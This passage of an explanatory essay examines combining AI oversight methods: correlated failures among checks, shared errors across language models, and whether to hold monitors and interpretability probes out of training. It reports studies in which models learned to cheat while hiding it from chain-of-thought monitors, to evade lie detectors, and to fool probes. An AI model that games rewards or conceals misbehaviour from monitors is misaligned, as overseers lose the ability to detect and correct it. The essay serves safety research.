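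*Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) used much smaller games, which made fuller tests practical. It tested each component both by adding it to DQN and by removing it from Rainbow. The effect of a component varied from game to game, and removing distributional learning sometimes improved performance, but the full combination was still the best choice overall. Results were less clear in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which similarly combined its best design choices. One of the resulting programs did about as well or better when researchers undid individual choices.

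### Combinations that leave no record

Hessel and colleagues combined improvements that had each worked well alone and that addressed different problems. Their success shows that such improvements can work together, but not how often an arbitrary set would. The wider literature is selected in a similar way, because researchers are more likely to publish combinations that worked, and there are no results for combinations that nobody tried.

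The bias can be large even if everyone is honest. Suppose researchers test 200 combinations that have no real effect, using the usual threshold for statistical significance. About five will show a significant improvement by chance. Someone who reads only about those five will conclude that combining methods usually helps.

Researchers who drop methods that fail alone, as they might have dropped plain text completion, also never learn what those methods could do in combination with others. AuditBench added only one tool to chat in each configuration, so it did not test tools together. Its 12 tools make 66 pairs, and testing them all at 896 runs each would take about 59,000 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues have released the models and the agent, so other teams can test the pairs whose tools find different behaviours.

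The choice of test cases matters when evaluating interpretability tools. The tool described earlier, which translates activations into English, helped auditors find a planted motive. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested it and two other tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30.

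An AI agent read the original conversation and predicted whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of the three tools, each of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved predictions on average for either of the two models studied or any of the three families of predicting agent. An overnight automated search for better ways to use the tools didn't help either. The tools improved some predictions, but in other cases they missed or misrepresented what mattered. The descriptions in English explicitly stated that one thing caused another for only 0.6% of the changes that altered behaviour.

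This test covered only one use of the tools, most of the behaviours were simple, and the tools could only read activations, not alter them. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that it is generally impossible to tell how much evidence interpretability tools added in the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models, because most case studies in these reports don't compare the tool with an investigator who reads only the transcript. Investigators can also choose to present cases where a tool's output was unusually specific. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) raises the related problem that interpretability results on models with planted behaviours depend strongly on how researchers trained those models.

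## Whether combined methods fail on the same cases

Developers who use several oversight methods hope that one will catch what another misses. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, where a system has several layers of protection and an accident happens only if all fail at once. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to this idea when they describe their approach to safety.

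The benefit of combining methods depends on whether they fail on the same cases. If two checks each miss 10% of a model's bad outputs and their misses are independent, 1% of bad outputs get past both. If they miss exactly the same outputs, 10% get through and the second check adds nothing. The difference grows as more methods are added. In Dung and Mai's example, ten techniques each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

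### Why separate teams don't produce independent failures

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that teams with no contact don't necessarily make unrelated mistakes. The paper is about programs written to the same specification, but its argument applies equally well to checks on an AI system.

Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a check developed in a certain way will miss case *x*. On any one case, two separately developed checks miss independently, so both miss it with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all cases gives

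P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is the variance in difficulty across cases, which is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose that half the cases are easy and half are hard, and that each check misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones. Each check then misses 10% overall, but both miss (0.02² + 0.18²)/2 = 1.64%, not the 1% expected if their misses were independent. A case that the first check misses is probably hard, so the second check misses 16.4% of those cases.

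The problem is worse when the hard cases are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which every program handles the same 99% of requests correctly. A typical program fails on 0.58% of requests, and a typical pair fails together on 0.37%, about 110 times as often as it would if their failures were independent. The failures that worry AI developers most are also rare and hard to detect.

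Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both miss) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>] · E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance can be negative if the second check is strong where the first is weak. If the first check misses 2% of easy cases and 18% of hard ones, and the second misses 18% of those easy cases and 2% of the hard ones, then 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36% of each group gets past both. That is lower than the 1% expected if the checks were independent, although each check still misses 10% by itself.

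The teams work separately in both calculations, so the whole difference between 1.64% and 0.36% comes from which cases are hard for each method. However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, so a team that hopes for one has to measure it.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known experiment on independence dates from 1986, when some engineers were using N-version programming, which means running several versions of a critical program side by side and acting on the majority output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project, then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared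 their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while the paper's test statistic implies there would have been about 126 such inputs if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programmers who worked far apart still made the same mistakes. Nine were in Virginia and 18 in California, and in the preliminary analysis all the common faults involved programs from both places. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is either 0° or 180°. More than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision.

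Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the problem was small, the testing inadequate and the programming casual, and that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the critics had counted identical faults and had never tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and many in the 1986 experiment did. They added that a NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, had also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent. The reply is one side's account, but the critics' published remarks quoted in it contain no statistical test that supports independence.

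Redundancy still reduced failures on average in the experiment. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while a majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on roughly one. In an earlier experiment by one of the critics, voting reduced failures only from 27% to 20%, though that experiment used only 100 inputs and may have included unusually difficult ones. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that some three-program systems in the 1986 experiment were less reliable than some single programs. An oversight team can reasonably expect a second check to help, but it can't calculate how much from the two checks' separate miss rates.

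### Checks that find different faults

People looking for faults in the same program are a closer parallel to oversight. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) analysed an experiment on simulated railway-signalling software. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs. Twenty-seven students looked for them by reading the code, and 36 others by testing how the program behaved.

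| Who looked for faults | Faults missed in program 1 | Faults missed in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code reader | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In the second program, 94% of testers but only 15% of code readers missed one fault, while 81% of code readers but only 28% of testers missed another. The covariance between the two methods' miss rates was therefore negative, and a pair of one tester and one code reader would do better than if the methods failed independently. In the first program the covariance was slightly positive, but a mixed pair would still do better than two code readers. Nobody worked in pairs, so the pair figures are calculated from individual results, and 16 faults are too few to generalise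 from.

The paper also proves more generally that if two rounds of method *A* leave as many faults as two rounds of method *B*, then one round of each leaves no more than two rounds of either. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[θ<sub>A</sub>θ<sub>B</sub>] ≤ √(E[θ<sub>A</sub>²] · E[θ<sub>B</sub>²]), and it holds even when the two methods find mostly the same cases hard. When one method is much worse than the other, one round of each may leave more faults than two rounds of the better method, because the weaker method can miss so much that its different strengths don't make up for it.

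Code readers and testers used different information and different procedures. A debate judge and a probe seem to differ in the same way, since the judge reads arguments and the probe reads activations. Two judges that read the same transcript differ much less, even if separate companies built them. But a difference in inputs can be superficial. Li and colleagues' probes, for example, may have picked up little more than the text itself. Littlewood and colleagues (2001) similarly warn that safety-system sensors that work on different physical principles may break down independently while the designers of the processing behind them still make the same mistakes.

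### Mistakes that language models share

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have revived interest in N-version programming by making programs cheap to write. Language models are also a shared component of many oversight methods, since the debater, critic, judge and red-teaming system may all be language models.

Recent measurements suggest that different companies' models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the human range comes from another study and a surprising event will make any sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

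*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to make rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Errors by different models had a correlation of 0.591. When *N* estimates have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. For 30 estimates this gives 1.65, and at the same correlation no number of extra models would raise it above 1.7. Errors in the answer key explained little of the overlap. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families, so choosing a judge from another company would not have helped much on this task.

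Voting can fail for the same reason. On the multiple-choice legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The vote also gave weak and strong models equal weight, which probably contributed to its lower accuracy.

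Confidence doesn't reliably expose shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got the same six wrong, and the wrong answers GPT-4.1 shared with Claude were generally high-confidence. The sample is small, and one comparison, based on 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant.

Some agreement on wrong answers is also due to chance, especially when there are few answer options. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this. Among cases where at least one of two models is wrong, it compares how often both give the same wrong answer with how often they would by chance. Oversight researchers could apply the same measure to judges' verdicts.

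Most of these studies tested models on answering questions, not on judging other models' work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises the same concern about AI judges. Judges can make the same mistake together, as when the jury of three OpenAI models described earlier unanimously accepted a faulty security analysis.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai asked which alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. Two of their seven techniques are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and from AI feedback (RLAIF), and a third is debate. The others are:

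- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on labels from a weaker supervisor.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of activation linked to concepts such as honesty, and alters them to change a model's behaviour.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains those systems on the combined results.

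The table below restates their judgements. "Yes" means that the technique may fail under the condition in that column.

| Technique | High cost | Extreme or sudden progress | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Answers hard to check | Unsafe generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
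| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"High cost" means that developers may refuse to use the technique because it is too expensive or reduces performance too much. Early deception means that a model starts pretending to share its developers' aims before training ends. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Unsafe generalisation means that good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

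The three cheapest training methods, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, have almost the same weaknesses, so on this analysis combining them adds little protection. Debate and representation engineering look complementary. In a debate, an honest opponent could expose a deceptive model, even one that might fool representation engineering because its deception began before researchers applied the technique. Representation engineering doesn't need a second AI system, which might collude with the first, or anyone to decide whether a difficult answer is correct. Dung and Mai conclude that the pair would prevent almost all of the seven failures if the two techniques are compatible, and recommend more research on fitting debate into standard training.

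That conclusion depends on the table's entries, which are judgements rather than measurements. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, and some of the entries that matter most for this pair of techniques look optimistic. They judge that early deception would not make debate fail, partly because of mathematical results in which honest strategies win, but the critics in DeepMind's experiment nitpicked even when instructed to be honest brokers. They also judge that representation engineering would not fail on very capable models, although even small models learned to satisfy a frozen probe while still giving harmful replies.

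The choice of rows and columns also affects how much overlap appears. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and adversarial testing, so red teaming is missing, as is citation. They also left out weaknesses specific to one technique, such as the possibility that people find false arguments as persuasive as true ones. A longer list might make debate look either more or less distinctive.

A "Yes" in two rows doesn't mean the two techniques fail on the same cases. In the first calculation above, both checks would get a "Yes" for hard cases, yet using both reduced the misses from 10% to 1.64%. Readers can use the table to choose which pairs to test, but not to work out the joint failure rate.

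Table and text also disagree in four places:

- The table marks representation engineering as vulnerable to unsafe generalisation, and one passage explains why. The discussion then describes early deception as its only weakness among those listed for debate.
- The text says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table clears it of both.
- The text calls extreme or sudden progress a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table has "unclear".
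- The table treats representation engineering as cheap, but the discussion gives it a moderate cost.

Dung and Mai's 2025 preprint contains the same discrepancies, so publication did not resolve them. The first discrepancy matters most because it means the recommended pair shares a weakness. Both layers could fail at once if good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

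### What joint training may do to the differences

Protection depends on the methods having different weaknesses, so joint training could do harm by making the methods more alike. The best available theory concerns software teams. In *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, Salako and Strigini (2013) extended the two earlier models to teams that share influences such as test cases or corrections to a specification. They proved that if two teams work in the same way, giving each a separate influence of the same kind instead of a shared one never raises the expected rate of joint failure.

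Suppose two oversight methods learn from one grader, which is equally likely to be good or bad on a given type of case. Each method misses 2% of those cases if the grader is good and 18% if it is bad, and their misses are otherwise independent. Both methods then miss the same case 1.64% of the time. With two graders whose quality is independent, one for each method, that rate falls to 1%. Joint training on a single judge's verdicts resembles sharing a grader, since every method trained on those verdicts can learn to miss any type of error that the judge misses.

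Separation has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. Airbus used different versions of software on several aircraft, but Boeing decided against this for the 777 because doing so would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, who catch errors in the requirements by talking to each other. Salako and Strigini argue that the choice need not be between full separation and none. Sharing a correction may make each version more reliable but also make the remaining failures more likely to coincide, so it can help or hurt overall.

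In Salako and Strigini's model, a shared influence reduces joint failure when it makes a case harder for one team and easier for the other. An oversight team could try to create this effect by training a probe on harmful replies that a debate judge had accepted. The probe might get worse at detecting other harmful replies, but the judge already catches many of those. The team needs ground truth to know which verdicts were wrong, because retraining the probe on the judge's own verdicts would make joint failure more likely, as noted earlier.

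The software theory doesn't cover how training changes the model being checked. Training that rewards a model for passing two checks also rewards bad outputs that both miss, so those outputs may become more common even if neither check changes. This is one reason to train with one method and audit with another.

Testing each method individually would not reveal a loss of diversity. For example, two checks could each miss 10% of bad outputs before and after joint training, while the share that both miss rises from 0.36% to 1.64%. A team can detect this by running both checks on the same known bad outputs at each stage and counting how many both miss.

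Very low joint miss rates are much harder to verify. By the standard calculation in Littlewood and colleagues' review, showing with 99% confidence that fewer than one bad output in 1,000 gets past both checks requires testing about 4,600 bad outputs without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software.

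## Keeping a method out of training so that it can test the result

Once a developer has trained a model to satisfy an oversight method, a good score on that method is weak evidence that the model is safe. Many alignment researchers therefore want developers to keep some methods out of training as held-out checks, so that their results stay informative. This argument for separation applies even if joint training is easy and accurate, and it gets stronger as training works better.

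### How training uses up a check

Hardly anyone disputes that training changes a model in whatever direction raises its score. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, points out in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that all model training optimises some proxy for the behaviour developers want.

The argument also requires that a model can score well without having the property the score is meant to measure, which depends on the method. A model trained to pass GopherCite's word-for-word quotation check will quote real passages, and the check will be as accurate after training as before. But a rater can wrongly judge that a quotation supports a claim, and a probe for dishonesty can also be wrong.

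If a model can score well on a method without having the property the method is meant to measure, training on that score rewards two kinds of change. The model can stop misbehaving, or it can misbehave in ways the method misses. Both raise the score, so researchers can no longer use it to tell which change occurred. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" (quoted in Steven Byrnes, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026). In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned it into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the techniques they use to inspect how the model produced it. He called breaking this rule "the Most Forbidden Technique".

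In July 2026 Reis and La Cava proposed a principle of strategic diversity, which here means that the methods that check a model should differ from those that shaped it. They give the example of a cleaner and an inspector who use the same lamp. The cleaner leaves any dirt the lamp doesn't show, and the inspector then passes the room. A careless inspector with a different lamp might find dirt that a more careful one with the same lamp would miss. Training can make the problem worse, because it acts like a cleaner who is paid according to what the lamp shows and gradually learns where its light doesn't reach.

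### When penalties produce concealment

The best-known evidence is the OpenAI study mentioned earlier, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Baker and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. According to the summary in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. A developer relying on that monitor would have wrongly concluded that the model's behaviour had improved.

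Baker and colleagues showed the monitor only the model's reasoning, to study the pressure on reasoning by itself. The same essay cites Josh Levy's objection that honest work might have been easier to learn than concealment if the monitor had also seen the model's actions. The experiment therefore shows that penalties can lead to concealment, but not how often they would with a monitor that also saw the actions.

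Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a way to predict when training will make a model's reasoning less useful to monitors. They divide the reward into one part for the model's output and another for its reasoning. The two parts conflict if the reasoning that leads to high-scoring outputs is also the reasoning that the developer penalises, for example when cheating raises the output score but admitting it lowers the reasoning score. Training on conflicting parts did make the models' reasoning less useful to monitors. The framework predicts no such loss when the parts are unrelated, and an improvement when they support each other.

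The accuracy of the detector matters too. The AI safety organisation FAR used a lie detector to help label training examples in a setting where the human labellers preferred lies that went undetected. In one form of reinforcement learning, training with a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies produced models that evaded it and lied more than 85% of the time. With a detector that caught more than about 80%, models lied less than 25% of the time. A strong penalty for moving away from the original, honest model had a similar effect. Using several monitors may also help. In an Anthropic experiment, a model trained against either of two monitors alone learned to use its reasoning to get past that monitor, but a model trained against both did not learn to get past them.

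These results count against the view that training on a check always spoils the model. However, as in DeepMind's debate training, the researchers relied on known answers to measure what the models had learned. Without known answers, a developer would need some other measurement that was not used in training, and a held-out check is meant to provide one.

### What a reserved check is worth

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts an example by Matt MacDermott that puts numbers on the difference between training and testing. Suppose 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer uses the test only to discard finished models, Bayes' rule gives the share of accepted models that are aligned:

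*P*(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If the developer instead penalises models during training for failing the test, and they can easily learn to get around it, almost every model passes, but the share that are aligned stays at 10%.

MacDermott's example assumes that the penalty never makes a misaligned model aligned. The table below uses a more favourable assumption, that the penalty corrects half of the misaligned models and teaches the other half to pass the original test, *A*. It also adds a second test, *B*, which has the same error rates as *A* and whose errors are independent of *A*'s.

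| How the developer uses the tests | Accepted models that are aligned | Training runs per accepted model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 1 |
| Test with *A* | 50% | 5.6 |
| Test with *A* and *B* | 90% | 11.1 |
| Train on *A* | 55% | 1 |
| Train on *A* and *B* | 78% | 1 |
| Train on *A*, test with *B* | 92% | 1.9 |

Using both tests only to discard models works well, but it wastes more training runs than most developers of large models could afford. Training on one test and reserving the other to check the result works slightly better and costs much less.

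The ranking depends on how often the penalty really corrects a model. If it corrected 90% of misaligned models, training on both tests would be slightly better, with 99.1% of models aligned compared with 98.9%. If it corrected none, training on both would leave 10% aligned, while training on *A* and testing with *B* would give 50%. A developer needs to know the correction rate to choose between the two, and can't learn it from a test that the models were trained on.

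The benefit also depends on *B* catching what *A* now misses. If every model that had learned to get past *A* also got past *B*, the last row of the table would fall from 92% to 52%. Correlated failure therefore matters more for a held-out check than for two checks on a fixed set of outputs, because training adds to the cases that *A* misses.

### How far the comparison with test data goes

Machine-learning researchers train a model on one set of examples and measure its accuracy on another, because a model can do well on familiar examples by memorising them. Supporters of held-out checks want to treat oversight methods similarly, keeping some out of training so that they can test the result. However, a method differs from a set of examples in ways that affect the advice.

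A good test set comes with correct answers, while a held-out probe or judge can be wrong even if no model has ever trained against it. Keeping a method out of training only preserves whatever accuracy it had.

Training can also damage a method that it never used. A probe reads the model itself, so it can become inaccurate as the model changes, whereas the label on a test photograph stays the same. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), by Thomas McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability company, describes the drift in what a model's components mean during training as perhaps the most challenging problem for tools of this kind. Developers who fitted a probe before training need to check it again on known cases afterwards.

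Oversight methods are harder to separate than a collection of photographs, which researchers can split at random and be fairly sure that neither half reveals what is in the other. Because language models share many mistakes, a model that learns to satisfy one judge may also satisfy another. For this reason, one reader who replied to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* wanted developers to avoid training on anything even remotely similar to the reserved test.

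Reserving a method can also do more harm than reserving data. Training on a few thousand fewer photographs rarely makes much difference, but a fault that only one method can detect will go uncorrected if that method is kept out of training. The essay's author, who favours training on some imperfect measures of good behaviour, compares doing so to raising children. Parents don't usually avoid teaching a child how to behave in some situations just to see whether their other lessons carry over. The author concedes that the analogy is imperfect, and it leaves out an important difference. Parents can watch a child for years before trusting them with anything dangerous, whereas a developer may release a model to millions of people within weeks.

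Test sets and held-out methods both become less reliable with repeated use. A developer who revises the training recipe after every failed test, and stops at the first pass, may have found a recipe whose faults the test misses. MacDermott's calculation avoids this problem by drawing each new training idea independently from a list. Beren Millidge, whom the essay also cites, suggests using methods from the statistics of repeated testing to apply more scrutiny to models that have been through more rounds of revision.

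### The dispute over model internals

In February 2026 this argument became a public dispute about interpretability. Goodfire wanted to use interpretability to influence what a model learns from each example. McGrath gives the example of a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on this text teaches the model to do both. Developers might be able to keep only the arithmetic by breaking the update to the model into labelled parts. Critics saw this as the forbidden technique, and worried that Goodfire might sell it to leading AI developers.

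Nanda replied that the idea deserved research because some goals are easier to specify with a model's internals than with its behaviour, such as ensuring that it doesn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching. He also saw no fundamental reason why training on behaviour should be acceptable and training on internals forbidden, and thought only experiments could settle the question. He didn't claim that using the technique on the most advanced models would do more good than harm.

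Bronson Schoen answered that developers need a held-out detector. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's chain of thought and, beneath that, its activations. If the developer trains on the activations and the warning signs disappear, the model may only have learned to represent the same misbehaviour differently, and the developer has no deeper signal left to check.

In Nanda's view, this treats interpretability as a single tool when it is many. If linear probes stop working, more complex probes may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A probe for one concept might also fail while probes for others keep working. He acknowledged that all of these tools might be fragile, but didn't want researchers to abandon a promising approach because of untested assumptions.

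He also questioned how much there was to lose. He had no lie detector that he trusted, and he considered the interpretability results in Anthropic's safety reports experimental and thought no conclusion rested on them. The auditing results described earlier, including those of Karvonen and colleagues, are mixed, and a weak test is less worth preserving. But an unreliable tool may improve, and a developer who has already trained models against it may not benefit from the improvement.

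Schoen and Nanda also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Schoen expects companies to adopt any useful technique until someone shows that it causes concealment, and he thinks this puts the burden on the wrong side. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily show concealment if it occurred. They would then have to show either that the technique had failed at its purpose or that the tool it broke was valuable. That standard would be hard to meet for a tool whose main value lies in future audits, which supports Schoen's caution.

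Nanda considered the research relatively safe, partly because adding interpretability to the training of leading models would take so much work that companies would need a strong reason to do it. Another participant thought a simple version would take only a few days. Nanda conceded that this version would be easier to add than he had suggested, but he still expected companies to resist the added complexity.

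### Fixed and retrained probes

How a developer trains against a probe affects how well the probe still works as a test. The developer can add a linear probe's score to the training error and calculate how to change the activations to lower the score. The derivative of the score with respect to the activations is the probe's weights, so training adjusts the model using the exact direction the probe reads. The developer can instead use reinforcement learning and subtract the score from the reward, which measures how good a whole reply was but doesn't specify how to change the activations. Nanda suspected that this would be less harmful. A commenter expected the opposite, because the first method might defeat only the probe it used, while reinforcement learning might teach the model to evade many. Nanda replied that he would rather run the experiments.

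Nanda distinguishes a fixed probe from one that developers retrain regularly, say every 100 steps. A model trained against a fixed probe can lower the probe's score by moving the relevant information out of the direction the probe reads, but a new probe can probably still find it. A regularly retrained probe finds the information again each time, so the pressure continues until the model either changes its behaviour or represents the information in a form that such probes can't read. Nanda expects retraining the probe to work better as a training method but to do more damage to later tests. The earlier experiment with refitted probes supports the first prediction.

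One commenter argued that a model that has already moved information to a place where a new probe can find it may keep doing so, which would make another round of retraining no riskier than the last. Nanda replied that repetition creates the risk, because each round adds pressure on the model not to be readable at all. Neither had measurements. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one against a fixed probe and one against a retrained probe, and then fitting several kinds of new probes to both.

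In a third arrangement, Goodfire's researchers used a probe for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as a reward, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the original model as the copy read the new model's text. The score didn't use the new model's own activations, so the model could raise its reward only by writing different text. McGrath reports that the method reduced hallucinations through billions of tokens of training and that the probe still detected them when applied to the trained model. This is encouraging, though hallucination may be an easy case. Nanda notes that training tends to take the easiest route to a higher score, so a detector only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn. A model can often avoid a false statement by admitting that it doesn't know, but it may have no such easy alternative when cheating is the only way to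 complete a task.

McGrath accepts that using interpretability in training is in tension with using it as a test. He proposes using different tools for each. Training needs tools that take little compute and can run constantly, such as sparse autoencoders, while a single thorough test before release can use tools that take much more, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model at length. He says the plan's main limit is that many interpretability tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, which restricts how different the two sets of tools can be. Goodfire calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in training a leading model, and its critics largely agree.

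Byrnes considers straightforward training of this kind on language models "almost definitely a very bad idea", but defends research into a different design. In his account of the human brain, beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong, and desires change in response to rewards. If a tool read a system's beliefs and the tool's output affected only the system's desires, training wouldn't directly push the beliefs to become unreadable. Byrnes later added that rewards could still reinforce an undetected form of deception if one arose by chance. Language models don't store beliefs and desires separately, so developers can't simply apply this design to them.

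### What developers can still combine

The argument for holding out a check concerns the scores used to train a particular model, so researchers can still study methods together. One team can build debate and interpretability tools side by side and test them on the same cases. It can also train experimental models against every tool it has, to learn how each one degrades, as long as it doesn't later rely on those tools to certify the same models.

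Developers can also combine the results of several methods after training. If the combined results reveal a problem, penalising the model for it would turn the test into a training signal. Other responses preserve more of the test's value. If a model cheated because a programming task had a loophole, developers can close the loophole and train again without rewarding the model for passing the test. They can also discard the model or return to an earlier version.

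The argument allows a developer to train on one method and reserve another for testing if the two are different enough, for example by training with debate and auditing with probes. Kenton and colleagues suggest keeping a stronger judge out of training, but this is a weaker safeguard because both judges read the same arguments. The argument rules out training on every available method. It also rules out treating a clean result from a method used in training as independent evidence of safety.

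Developers can also accidentally train against a method they meant to reserve for testing. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they hide the chain of thought from the judges used in alignment training, yet Anthropic has repeatedly trained against it by mistake. A developer that wants to reserve a method therefore needs controls on which signals can reach training, similar to the access controls Sculley and colleagues recommend.

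## Dividing the research and choosing when to combine it

How to divide the research and when to combine the results is a separate decision from which techniques to use in training a model. For example, a laboratory can keep a probe out of training and still seat the people who build the probe next to the people who run debates. Economists and philosophers of science have studied this decision in other fields, and some of their arguments are quantitative.

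### Why several attempts at each part can beat several whole systems

In their book *Design Rules* (2000), the business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark compared a modular design to a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something. A team that works on a separate part can try a replacement and keep it only if it is better. A bad attempt wastes only the effort that went into it, so the option is more valuable when the results vary more.

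*The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, a later paper on the same method, defines *Q*(*k*) as the expected best outcome of *k* attempts run in parallel. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, the best of five attempts is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical one. Suppose that the quality of a whole system has a standard deviation of 10 points and is the sum of four equal, independent parts. Variances add, so each part has a variance of 100/4 = 25 and a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected gains over a typical system are

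best of five whole systems: 1.16 × 10 ≈ 11.6 points

best of five attempts at each part: 4 × 1.16 × 5 ≈ 23.3 points

Both approaches require building 20 parts. A team that chooses among five whole systems has to accept a system's weak parts along with its strong ones, while a team that chooses part by part can pick from 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 combinations. The first team would have to build about 60 whole systems to expect an equally good result. With *m* parts instead of four, the advantage of choosing part by part is a factor of √*m*.

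In *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, Clark and Baldwin (2002) subtract the cost of creating the modular design from this kind of gain. They also find that a part's option value depends on what each experiment costs and on how much the part's design constrains other parts.

The calculation assumes that the parts' values add up, that the interfaces between them stay fixed, and that someone can judge each part by itself. Choosing part by part can also work without strict addition, as long as the best version of each part stays the best whatever the other parts are like. Interaction effects that reverse the ranking of a part's versions, such as those described earlier, violate even this weaker condition.

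Agreeing on the interfaces can be a major project. According to the podcast The Innovation Show, IBM's customers once had to rewrite their software by hand whenever they bought a faster machine, so they refused to upgrade. IBM shut a group of engineers in a Connecticut motel until they had agreed on design rules that would let software for one machine run on the next. The result was the System/360. Researchers have not agreed on comparable rules for what a probe should read in a model that is still changing.

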